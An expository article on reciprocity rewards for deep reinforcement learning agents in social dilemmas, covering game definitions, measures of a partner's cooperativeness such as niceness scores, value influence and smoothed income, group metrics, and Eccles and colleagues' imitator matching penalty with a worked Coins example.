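# Rewards that pay deep reinforcement learning agents for reciprocating their partners' cooperation

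## Social dilemmas, selfish learners and rewards added in training

A reciprocity reward is an extra reward that a programmer adds to a learning agent's training, on top of the points the agent earns in the game. Its size depends on both how the agent treats a partner and how that partner has behaved. The idea comes from work on social dilemmas, games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if all of them do. Agents that learn only from their own points tend to do badly in such games. People often do better, and one long-standing explanation is reciprocity, the habit of helping those who have helped and harming those who have harmed. A reciprocity reward encourages agents to learn the same habit.

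### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its world, $s$, takes an action, $a$, and receives a number, the reward $r$. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes those probabilities. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

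$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *state value* $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it keeps following its policy. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then goes back to its policy. The difference between them is the *advantage*,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which measures how much better $a$ is than the agent's usual play in that state. If usual play is worth 10 points and one particular move is worth 12, the move has an advantage of 2. Many training methods come down to making moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.

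When several agents share an environment, each agent's $V$ and $Q$ depend on what the others do. A *selfish learner*, also called a "naive learner", trains on its own game reward and treats the other players as part of the environment. Because those players are also learning, its environment keeps changing.

### When a game is a social dilemma

Take a game of one round in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe it: $R$ to each player if both cooperate, $P$ to each if both defect, $T$ (for temptation) to a player who defects against a cooperator, and $S$ (for sucker) to the cooperator on the other end. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count the game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

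1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
4. $T > R$ (greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

A dilemma with only greed is a game of Chicken, one with only fear is a Stag Hunt, and one with both is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt that Leibo and colleagues use as an example, two cooperators get 4 each and a player who defects against a cooperator gets only 3, so nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. But a lone cooperator gets 0, while two defectors get 1 each, so a player who doubts that the partner will cooperate does better to defect. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, state the conditions for greed and fear separately for each player, so that they also cover games where the players' payoffs differ.

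In most games, no single action counts as cooperating. Fishing sustainably, for instance, takes a long series of moves. Leibo and colleagues therefore label whole policies as cooperating or defecting. They sort policies into these two sets, play members of the sets against each other for full episodes, and enter the average returns in the four cells of the payoff matrix. If these returns meet the four conditions, the game is a *sequential social dilemma*. Sorting the policies requires a measure of behaviour and cut-offs for the two sets. In one of their games, where players gather apples and can temporarily remove a rival with a beam, the measure is how often an agent fires the beam. Cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, so policies that fall between the cut-offs belong to neither set.

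For larger groups, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the four cells with two curves, which show what a cooperator and a defector earn for each possible number of other cooperators. A game is a social dilemma if cooperators earn more when everyone cooperates than they would if everyone defected or if they cooperated alone. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma *intertemporal* if defecting is the best choice over a short horizon but harms the group later.

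### Four games

**The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma** repeats the one-round game with the same partner. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs, with the agent's own points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. Each agent averages −1 per round if both always cooperate and −2 if both always defect. If an agent remembers only the previous round, five probabilities describe its whole policy: its chance of cooperating in the first round and its chance after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.

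**Coins** comes from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). Two players, red and blue, move around a 5×5 grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. When both players pick up every coin they can reach, on average half the coins each one takes are the other's colour, so the gains and losses cancel to zero. (The text of *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) gives the loss as 1, but its illustration of the game has 2, and only 2 produces the zero.) In the version in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), an episode lasts 500 steps and a perfectly cooperative pair can collect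 about 50 points between them.

**Cleanup** is a public goods game, played here by five players. Apples worth 1 point each grow in a field, and a river some way off fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode of 1,000 steps starts just past that level, so someone has to clean the river before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no points and takes the cleaner away from the apples, so a player does best by staying in the field while others clean.

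In **Harvest**, also for five players and 1,000 steps, the challenge is to avoid using up a shared resource. Apples are again worth 1 point, and an apple regrows only if others remain close by. Hughes and colleagues set the chance of regrowth per step at 0.05 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and 0 with none. Once players have picked a patch bare, it doesn't regrow until the episode ends. Players cooperate by leaving apples alone, rather than by doing a job as in Cleanup. In both games, players can also fine each other with a beam, and a hit takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

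### Why selfish learners end in mutual defection

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The endlessly repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, including cooperative ones that selfish learners could in principle reach, but they mostly don't. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of selfish learners 50 times, and the agents averaged −1.98 points per round, almost exactly the score for constant defection. They had learned to defect no matter what happened in the previous round.

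Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give the cleanest account of why. Suppose cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the partner a larger benefit $b$. Describe the partner by two probabilities: $p_2$, its chance of cooperating after the agent cooperates, and $q_2$, its chance of cooperating after the agent defects. The gap $r_2 = p_2 - q_2$ is the partner's degree of reciprocity. If the agent cooperates in a share $x_1$ of rounds over the long run, the partner cooperates in a share $x_2 = q_2 + r_2 x_1$. The agent's average payoff is then

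$$b x_2 - c x_1 = b q_2 + (b r_2 - c)\,x_1 .$$

More cooperation raises this payoff only if $r_2 > c/b$. With the payoffs in the table above, $c/b$ is one half, so the partner must be more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. At the start of training, agents' policies are close to random and hardly react to anything, so $r_2$ is around zero. Cooperating loses the agent a point and brings nothing back, so the agent learns to cooperate less, including in reply to the partner's cooperation. That lowers the agent's own degree of reciprocity, so the partner, which learns in the same way, has no reason to cooperate either.

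This model has only two numbers per player. A neural network in a grid world is more complicated, but the end point is similar. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran selfish training in Coins 100 times, and the agents converged on picking up coins of every colour. When the trained policies then played each other, a selfish pair averaged 2 points each and a pair trained to cooperate averaged 68.

Harvest adds a second difficulty, because a learner has to connect picking an apple now with a bare field several hundred steps later, and reinforcement learning is poor at linking causes to such distant effects. Eccles and colleagues observed that selfish groups did well early in training, when they were still slow at picking apples. As the agents got faster, they stripped the field earlier in each episode and the group's total fell. By the end of training, agents picked apples on average a tenth of the way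 through the episode, whereas steady picking would have put the average at the halfway point.

Selfish learners do not always end in mutual defection. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 of them all playing one another. The population ended in constant defection when every agent had the same learning rate, but when learning rates varied widely it reached a forgiving form of reciprocity and high payoffs, because the slow learners were still reciprocating when the others had become ready to respond to it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues got selfish agents to cooperate by training them against a varied pool of partners. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes results in which two learners reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection depending on the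 learning rate and the discount factor. The usual claim that selfish learners end in defection is best read as a claim about the standard set-up, where similar agents start from scratch and learn only against each other, and where the pull toward defection is strong.

### Tit-for-tat

The inequality $r_2 > c/b$ also means that a partner that reciprocates strongly enough makes cooperation the selfish choice. The strongest possible reciprocator is *tit-for-tat*, Anatol Rapoport's strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move. Its degree of reciprocity is 1, which exceeds $c/b$ in any game where cooperation gives the partner more than the cooperator gives up. Against such a partner, a selfish learner that follows the gradient of its own payoff moves toward cooperation.

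Tit-for-tat won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. It is *nice*, because it starts by cooperating; *clear*, because a partner can easily work it out and adapt; *provocable*, because it retaliates against harmful play; and *forgiving*, because it cooperates again as soon as the partner does.

Eccles and colleagues turned these properties into requirements for an agent that learns to reciprocate alongside a selfish one. To be nice, the agent should not behave badly at the start of training, because otherwise its partner might never discover that cooperation is beneficial. To be clear, it must respond within the same episode, in time for the partner to adapt. It must also be provocable, which means responding to harmful play in kind, and forgiving, which means letting its memory of past harm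 fade.

Tit-for-tat does not work directly in games like Cleanup because it needs two labelled moves, cooperate and defect, and a partner whose last move it can copy. An agent standing among the apples cannot immediately copy a partner who has just cleaned a patch of river. It would first have to walk there, and it would need to have learned that cleaning is the behaviour to reciprocate. Programmers can write a rule by hand for switching between cooperation and defection, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did for Coins, or they can reward the agent for reciprocating and let it learn how.

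### What counts as a reciprocity reward

Such a payment is an *intrinsic reward*, a number that the training program computes and adds to the agent's game reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{game}} + r_{\text{intrinsic}} .$$

No other player receives the added reward or loses anything by it. It also doesn't measure how well the agent is doing, so a fair comparison between agents has to count only the game reward.

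Researchers have added many kinds of reward to make agents cooperate. Such a reward is reciprocal if the agent's own reward for the same helpful act, in the same state of the game, depends on what its partner did earlier. This test is based on the reward rather than the resulting behaviour because agents sometimes learn to reciprocate without any special reward.

**A shared group reward does not teach reciprocity.** Each agent trains on the sum of everyone's points. If the red player takes a blue coin, red gains 1 point and blue loses 2, so the shared reward is −1, compared with 0 for leaving the coin. These rewards are the same whether blue has spent the episode sparing red's coins or stealing them, so the agents learn to cooperate with anyone. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins matches, such a cooperator scored 58 points less against a selfish agent than a second selfish agent would have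 scored in its place. When they trained a new selfish learner against a fixed cooperator, it learned to exploit the cooperator. Eccles and colleagues add that a shared reward credits idle agents with other agents' work, which encourages laziness, and that in many real situations an agent has no access to anyone else's reward.

Peer incentivization differs from a reciprocity reward in whose reward changes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods under this name, in which agents reward or penalise each other directly. In "gifting", for example, an agent has an additional action that gives reward to another agent. In DRIVE, the paper's own method, neighbouring agents compare rewards and use the difference to adjust what both of them train on, so that an agent exploiting its neighbours is penalised. Like a reciprocity reward,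 such incentives can depend on what the other agent has done, and DRIVE's do. However, they change the other agent's learning problem at once, and they work only if its training counts them as reward, which can't be assumed when someone else built that agent. A reciprocity reward leaves the partner's reward function unchanged and affects the partner only through what the reciprocating agent does within the rules of the game. Those rules may allow fines, as in Cleanup and Harvest, where firing the beam is an ordinary move open to every player.

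**A reward for matching the partner passes the test.** Eccles and colleagues train an agent, the *imitator*, with a penalty that grows with the gap between its own recent helpfulness and its partner's. If the partner has cleaned a lot of river and the imitator very little, more cleaning by the imitator narrows the gap and shrinks the penalty. If both have been idle, the same cleaning opens a gap and increases the penalty, so its effect on the imitator's reward changes sign. The reward that Zhou and colleagues give their agents, called *Reciprocators*, passes in a similar way, because it is positive for helping a partner that has done more good than it has received and negative for helping one that has done net harm. Inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for receiving more or less reward than others, is a harder case because it responds to the agents' rewards, which only partly reflect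 how they have behaved.

To compute a matching bonus, the training program must measure how helpful the partner has been. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can count cooperative moves. Helpfulness is harder to measure in Harvest, because a player who holds back on purpose can leave the same apples on the ground as one who is just slow.

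## How an agent can measure its partner's cooperativeness

When a game labels each move as cooperation or defection, reciprocity can be measured by counting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), for example, groups the rounds of a repeated game by the opponent's previous move and calculates how often a language model cooperates in each group. A model counts as a strict reciprocator if it cooperates more than 60% of the time after the opponent cooperates and less than 10% after the opponent defects.

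Coins, Cleanup and Harvest don't label moves as cooperation or defection, so an agent can't measure its partner's cooperativeness by counting them. Programmers can instead write a measure by hand for each game, train a network to estimate how one player's actions change another's return, or use only the rewards each player has received.

### Scores written by hand

Eccles and colleagues wrote a separate score for each of their three games. Every action gets a number, $n(s,a)$, and a player's *niceness* is a running sum of those numbers in which older actions count for less:

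$$N_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \kappa^{\,t-i}\, n(s_i,a_i)$$

In Coins, $n$ is −1 when a player picks up a coin of the partner's colour and 0 otherwise. In Cleanup, $n$ is 1 when a player removes waste from the river and 0 otherwise. The decay factor $\kappa$ was 0.95 in every game, so an action loses half its weight in about 14 steps. A player who took a partner's coin 14 steps ago and takes another now has a niceness of about −1.5. With a larger $\kappa$, players would forgive more slowly.

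Harvest is harder, and Eccles and colleagues concede that it has no clear measure of this kind. The harmful act there is taking an apple that has few others around it, so they score each apple a player eats by the number of other apples within two squares, up to a maximum of 3. The cap fits the game's regrowth rule, under which a fourth neighbour makes no difference. If a player has eaten $k$ apples so far, its niceness is

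$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \kappa^{\,k-i}\,\text{sus}(\text{apple}_i),$$

where sus is the capped number of neighbours. This sum runs over apples and not over time steps, which partly solves the problem of telling restraint from slowness. Once a fast picker and a slow one have each eaten a good number of apples from equally dense patches, they have about the same score. But a player who eats nothing at all also has a score of zero, the same as a player who has eaten only isolated apples.

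These scores need only a record of what each player did. They don't use any player's rewards or require learning, so an experimenter can study how agents reciprocate without also asking whether the agents have learned what to reciprocate. However, someone has to write a new score for every game, and any behavior left out of the score isn't measured. For example, the Cleanup score ignores fines, so a player who cleans the river and fines everyone else could still count as nice.

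### The niceness network

Eccles and colleagues also built a version that learns $n$ instead of having it written in. Their *niceness network* predicts the imitator's return from the innovator's situation. (The innovator is the selfish learner that the imitator tries to match.) Let $G$ be the imitator's discounted return from the present step onward. The network estimates two quantities:

$$V(s^{\text{inv}}) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s^{\text{inv}}], \qquad Q(s^{\text{inv}},a^{\text{inv}}) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s^{\text{inv}},a^{\text{inv}}]$$

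The niceness of the innovator's action is the difference,

$$n = Q(s^{\text{inv}},a^{\text{inv}}) - V(s^{\text{inv}}).$$

This has the same form as an advantage, except that one agent takes the action and another receives the return. Suppose the imitator can expect 10 points given where the innovator is standing, but 8 if the innovator steps toward the imitator's coin. That step has a niceness of −2. The running sum works as before, with the learned $n$ replacing the hand-written one.

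The network learns by TD($\lambda$), a standard form of temporal-difference learning. After each step, the training program moves the network's earlier prediction toward the total of the reward received since then and the network's new prediction. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how many steps of real reward go into that total before the network's own predictions are used for the rest. Training requires the innovator's states and actions and the imitator's rewards, but not the innovator's rewards.

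The method uses two discount factors. The memory decay $\kappa$ determines how quickly old actions fade, and the discount inside $G$ determines how far into the future the network can credit effects to an action. Eccles and colleagues set the discount inside $G$ to 0.9 in Coins, where harm is immediate, and to 0.99 in Cleanup and Harvest. At 0.99, an apple that grows 69 steps after someone cleaned the river still counts for half.

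The program also has to measure how nice the imitator itself has been, so it feeds the imitator's states and actions into the same network, as though the imitator were the innovator. This makes sense only if both players have the same actions, observations and payoffs. In Coins these differ slightly because one player owns the red coins and the other the blue ones, so Eccles and colleagues swapped the colours in the innovator's view.

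One check of what the network had learned used 100 episodes of Coins, played with the final policies from a single training run. The innovator's niceness averaged −0.35 when it picked up the imitator's coin, −0.004 when it picked up its own coin, and 0.007 when it picked up nothing.

The network had therefore found the harmful act. The size of the number is more puzzling, because an owner loses 2 points when its coin is stolen. The network probably spreads the negative value over several steps. In an example from Eccles and colleagues, it also gives negative values to moves that bring the innovator closer to the imitator's coin. By the time the innovator is next to the coin, the imitator's expected return has already fallen, and the theft lowers it only a little further. The result is encouraging, but Coins is an easy test because its rules, unlike those of Harvest, determine which act is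 harmful.

### Value influence

Zhou and colleagues measure how much a single action by one player changes another player's expected return. The *value influence* of player $i$ on player $j$ is

$$VI_{i \to j}(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\, Q_j(s, a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action of all players at that step, and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is everyone's action except $i$'s. The first term is $j$'s expected return given the joint action. The sum is the *baseline*, which averages that expected return over all the actions $i$ might have taken, weighted by how often $i$ takes them, with everyone else's actions held fixed.

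In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, cooperating always gives the partner 2 points more than defecting. If a player cooperates half the time and only the current round counts, its baseline is midway between the partner's payoffs from the two actions, so its value influence is +1 when it cooperates and −1 when it defects.

In longer games, the measure splits into a part for the present and a part for the future:

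$$VI_{i \to j} = \big[r_j - \bar r_j\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[p(s') - \bar p(s')\big]\, V_j(s')$$

Here $p(s')$ is the probability that the game moves to state $s'$ after the actual joint action, and the bars mark averages over $i$'s usual actions. With the second bracket, cleaning a river can count as help because it makes states with more apples more likely, even though it changes nobody's reward immediately.

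Zhou and colleagues adapted their measure from Value of Interaction, which appears in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Value of Interaction encouraged agents with a shared goal to explore the parts of a game where they affect one another, and it did not address reciprocity. It averaged out the other agent's state as well as its action, and it described a whole policy, whereas Zhou and colleagues' version scores one action at one step.

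Value influence needs more data than the niceness network because it uses the full state and every player's action and rewards. But each player has its own $Q$, so the calculation does not depend on treating one player as a copy of the other. A network estimates the baseline by predicting $Q_j$ without $i$'s action as an input. Zhou and colleagues train that network on stored past episodes and update it only every few episodes. If the baseline followed the latest episode, a partner could make stealing look normal by stealing for a while.

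*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses nearly the same formula, but its agent, LASE, has less information because it works from its own observations and has to infer the partner's policy. LASE estimates a partner's friendliness by taking its own $Q$ for the joint action, subtracting the average $Q$ over the actions the partner might have taken, and dividing the result by a scaling constant. It uses the estimate to decide how much reward to give away.

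A more consequential change is to the baseline. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, compare the partner with a cooperator and not with the partner's own habits. For an agent $i$ watching partner $j$, the shortfall at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \sum_{a_j'} \pi^C(a_j' \mid s)\, Q_i(s,a_i,a_j') - Q_i(s,a_i,a_j).$$

The agent uses its own cooperative policy, $\pi^C$, to estimate what a cooperative partner would have done. (The paper's formula uses a $Q$ with an added cooperative term, which cancels because it does not depend on the partner's actual move.) The agent keeps a running total, $G_t = \max(0,\, G_{t-1} + \delta_t)$, and punishes the partner once the total passes a threshold. Because the total cannot drop below zero, a partner cannot build up credit for a later betrayal. The method needs the state, both players'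 actions and the agent's own rewards, but not the partner's. It assumes that the players have the same actions and face the same kind of game.

### Smoothed income

Another option is to judge players by their earnings. Hughes and colleagues give each player $i$ a *smoothed income*,

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t,$$

which adds the latest reward to a shrunken copy of the previous total. Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ lie between 0 and 1 and together set how fast old rewards fade. The smoothing is necessary because players earn at different moments. Without it, a player who has just eaten an apple would look rich for one step and poor the next.

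Smoothed income is the simplest of these measures to compute. It requires every player's rewards at every step, which Hughes and colleagues make visible to all their agents, but no information about actions. It is also the most indirect measure of cooperativeness, because it assumes that whoever earns more has been taking advantage of the others. That is a fair guess in Cleanup, where one player can stay in the field eating apples while another cleans the river, but a player can also earn more because it is better at finding apples.

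### Inferring altruism from behaviour

All of these measures score conduct or its results. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to recover the motive behind it. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from an agent's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Their model assumes that in a group of $n$, player $i$ acts to maximise

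$$R_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

The first term covers the player's own preferences. The player's *altruism level*, $w_i$, is 0 if it is selfish, 1 if it weighs the others' average reward as heavily as its own, and negative if it wants the others to do badly.

Altruism is hard to measure because an agent's tastes can produce the same behaviour. In one of Villin and Dimitrakakis's experiments, set in a simulated kitchen, some chefs earn reward for delivering dishes and others for cooking them. A chef who keeps delivering may like delivering, or may care about a colleague who does. Watching the same pair for longer doesn't reveal which, but pairing the chef with a different colleague can. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that with $n+1$ agents, each seen in two different groups, an observer can determine every altruism level exactly. The proof assumes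 that the agents are in a particular kind of equilibrium and that changing an agent's companions changes the effects of its actions enough.

One test used random three-player games with 512 states and 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. On a scale where 1 is the error expected from random guessing, the best method's error was 0.024 when the recordings covered four different groups and 0.352 when the same number of recordings came from a single group. In the kitchen, the corresponding errors were 0.008 and 0.076. Because an older method mixed up taste and altruism there, turning up the altruism of an AI partner built from that method's estimates did not help the human-like chef it worked with, and sometimes made the chef worse off.

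The approach has two problems as a basis for reciprocity. First, it is slow because it needs far more observation than a single episode provides, and it also requires the game's transition rules. Second, the model gives each player one fixed altruism level toward everybody. A tit-for-tat player has no fixed level, so it would look altruistic among cooperators and hostile among defectors. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave altruism that depends on past events to future work.

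The measures differ in what they compare a player with, as well as in the data they need:

| Measure | Point of comparison | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written score | The programmer's standard | Each player's actions and their effects in the game |
| Niceness network | The innovator's usual play | The innovator's states and actions, the imitator's rewards; the imitator's own states and actions to score itself |
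| Value influence | The actor's usual play | Full state, all actions, all rewards |
| Shortfall (Morri and colleagues) | A cooperator's play | Full state, both players' actions, own rewards |
| Smoothed income | Other players' earnings | All rewards |
| Inferred altruism | Selfish play | Many recordings from several groups, the game's transition rules |

### Hard cases

Luck can distort measures of cooperativeness. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) ran a version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. If two players aim at the waste and only one beam works, the hand-written score gives 1 to the lucky player and 0 to the other. Value influence and the niceness network should give both players the same credit, because a $Q$-value averages over the chance events that follow an action. Luck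 distorts smoothed income the most, since a player who happens to be standing where apples grow looks greedy. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that judging by outcomes is a known weakness in games with a lot of randomness.

Wei and colleagues respond by comparing the players' returns from the current step onward instead of their rewards so far, which removes the influence of past luck. But a return from a single episode still depends on luck later in that episode, which training has to average out.

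If a player in the same Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability $p$, its value influence, counting only the current round, is $2(1-p)$ when it cooperates and $-2p$ when it defects. At $p = 0.5$ these are +1 and −1, and at $p = 0.9$ they are +0.2 and −1.8. A player who always cooperates is fully predictable, so its value influence is exactly zero, even though its partner gains 2 points from it every round. A player who always defects also has a value influence of zero, despite the constant harm it does.

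By definition, the value influences of a player's actions always average to zero when weighted by how often the player takes each action. The measure therefore detects departures from a player's usual behaviour, but not how cooperative that usual behaviour is. Zhou and colleagues found that as a selfish partner's policy became predictable during training, its measured influence fell toward zero, and the Reciprocator's behaviour began to swing between cooperation and defection. Training the baseline on old episodes delays the problem, because the average still includes the partner's earlier and less helpful play, but it doesn't remove it.

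Measuring a partner against a fixed standard avoids this problem, but someone, or some earlier training, has to supply the standard. Under the hand-written score, the hundredth patch of waste counts as much as the first. Under Morri and colleagues' measure, a constant cooperator still scores zero, but zero there means that the partner has not fallen short of a cooperator, and a constant defector's total keeps growing.

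The niceness network gives a predictable innovator a score near zero too. However, it scores both players against the innovator's habits, so if the innovator always cleans and the imitator idles, the imitator should score below zero, which should preserve the gap between them. This works only if the network has learned how idling affects the other player, and it can't learn that from an innovator who always cleans.

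Eccles and colleagues train the niceness network only on the innovator's behaviour, so an imitator gets a more or less arbitrary score when it tries an action that the innovator rarely takes. To correct this, they add a training penalty that discourages the imitator from actions the innovator would be very unlikely to take. The agents often learned to cooperate without the penalty, but less reliably. Eccles and colleagues suggest that some acts help or harm others whatever policy the players follow, so a rough estimate would be good enough. Hand-written scores and smoothed income don't have this problem because neither requires an estimate.

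Demir and colleagues use a small example to show how income can mislead when players are unequal. Two players face the prisoner's dilemma, but one has a prior conviction that adds 5 years to any sentence. Suppose the first-time offender cooperates and the repeat offender defects. The cooperator gets 3 years and the defector gets 5. The defector has done worse, so measuring by income makes the defector look like the more cooperative of the two.

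Their remedy is to place each player within its own range, from a low $L_i$ to a high $H_i$, before comparing:

$$\text{relative income} = \frac{e_i^t - L_i}{H_i - L_i}$$

In the one-round example, the range runs from a player's worst possible prison sentence to its best, so the exploited cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 1, which is the right order. In longer games, $L_i$ and $H_i$ are the lowest and highest smoothed incomes the player has had so far in the episode. This could create a new distortion, because a player that has had only bad outcomes has a narrow range, and the best of those outcomes counts as 1.

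Eccles and colleagues point out that the niceness network cannot handle unequal players, because it relies on swapping one player for the other. Value influence can handle them, but it measures effects rather than effort. If one player's beam cleared three patches of waste and another's cleared one, the stronger player would get more credit for the same amount of work. The hand-written Cleanup score would give each of them 1 per successful shot. Which measure is better depends on whether an agent should reciprocate what its partner achieved or what it tried to do.

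### How experimenters judge a group

The measures so far are used to train an agent or guide its behaviour. Experimenters use other measures to judge how a whole group has done, and can calculate them after the episode with full access to what happened. Most come from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), in which Perolat, Beattie and colleagues argue that no single number can describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. Let $N$ be the number of players, $T$ the length of the episode and $R^i$ the undiscounted sum of player $i$'s game rewards.

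*Collective return*, or efficiency, is the group's total reward per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i} R^i}{T}\right]$$

*Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}$$

Gini-based equality equals 1 when everyone earns the same. If one player takes everything, it falls to $1/N$, which is 0.2 in a group of five. Morri and colleagues use a different formula for two players, $1 - |R^1 - R^2|/(R^1 + R^2)$, which falls to 0 when one player takes everything, so scores from the two formulas aren't directly comparable. Both formulas also fail when fines make returns negative. For example, two players with returns of 10 and −8 would have a Gini-based equality of −3.5.

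*Sustainability* is the average time at which players collect their rewards:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}[t \mid r_t^i > 0]$$

A low value means the group ate early and then ran out of food. Eccles and colleagues divide the value by the episode's length, so perfectly steady picking scores 0.5.

Perolat and colleagues add *peace*, for a game like Harvest in which a beam removes the player it hits for 25 steps. Peace is the average number of players still in the game at each step:

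$$P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_{i}\sum_{t} I_t^i\right]}{T},$$

where $I_t^i$ is 1 if player $i$ is out of the game at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

Some measures suit only one game. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues count the patches of waste that all players have removed. For Coins, Zhou and colleagues report the share of a player's coins that are its own colour:

$$\text{share of own coins} = \frac{\text{own coins collected}}{\text{all coins collected}}$$

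A player that collects coins indiscriminately has a share of about one half, and one that cooperates fully has a share of 1. The share doesn't measure how many coins a player gets, so Zhou and colleagues also plot the counts. These confirm that the selfish learner changed which coins it took and didn't simply collect fewer.

Perolat and colleagues' own experiment shows why it helps to use several measures at once. Their selfish agents, like those of Eccles and colleagues in Harvest, did worse as they got faster, at one point collecting less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. Later, collective return and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels. By then the agents had learned to knock each other out of the game, and the apples lasted because fewer players were left to eat them. Peace had fallen steadily, but a researcher who measured only collective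 return and sustainability could have concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

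## Paying an agent to match its partner's niceness

Eccles and colleagues train an innovator, which is an ordinary selfish learner, alongside an imitator, which loses reward whenever its niceness differs from the innovator's. Both learn from scratch at the same time, using the same algorithm and the same small neural network architecture. The innovator gets no information about how the imitator's reward works. If the imitator learns to reciprocate both good and bad treatment, the innovator should discover by trial and error that cooperating earns it more points.

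The niceness scores affect the imitator only through its reward. Like the innovator, it chooses actions based on what it observes in the game, so it has to detect and remember how the innovator behaves. Its network includes a memory component for this.

### The matching penalty

At each step the program calculates a running niceness for both agents and gives the imitator

$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = -\,(N_{\text{im}} - N_{\text{inv}})^2 .$$

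The penalty is zero when the two scores agree, and doubling the gap between them quadruples the penalty. An imitator loses the same reward whether it is nicer or meaner than the innovator by a given amount.

Both scores start each episode at zero. In Coins, the hand-written score counts only thefts, so zero is the best possible score. The imitator therefore gets the smallest penalty at the start by leaving the innovator's coins alone, as tit-for-tat would. In Cleanup, the score counts only cleaning, so zero is the worst possible score, and the imitator gets the smallest penalty by not cleaning until the innovator has done some. The penalty therefore produces a nice opening only in Coins, although Eccles and colleagues list starting nicely among their requirements.

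The penalty also has to encourage different behavior in the two games. In Coins, stealing a coin earns a point, so an imitator needs no encouragement to retaliate, and the difficulty is getting it to hold back when the innovator has behaved well. In Cleanup, the imitator has to do work that earns no reward to match the innovator's good behavior, and it can retaliate by staying among the apples.

### A worked example in Coins

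Suppose the innovator took the imitator's coins 10 steps ago and 2 steps ago. To make forgiveness quick, let the memory factor $\kappa$ be 0.9 and not the 0.95 of the experiments. Each theft counts −1 when it happens and fades after that, so the innovator's niceness is

$$N_{\text{inv}} = -(0.9^{10} + 0.9^{2}) = -(0.35 + 0.81) = -1.16 .$$

An imitator that has taken none of the innovator's coins has a niceness of 0 and a penalty of $1.16^2$, or 1.34. If it takes one, its niceness drops to −1, the gap shrinks to 0.16, and the penalty falls to 0.03.

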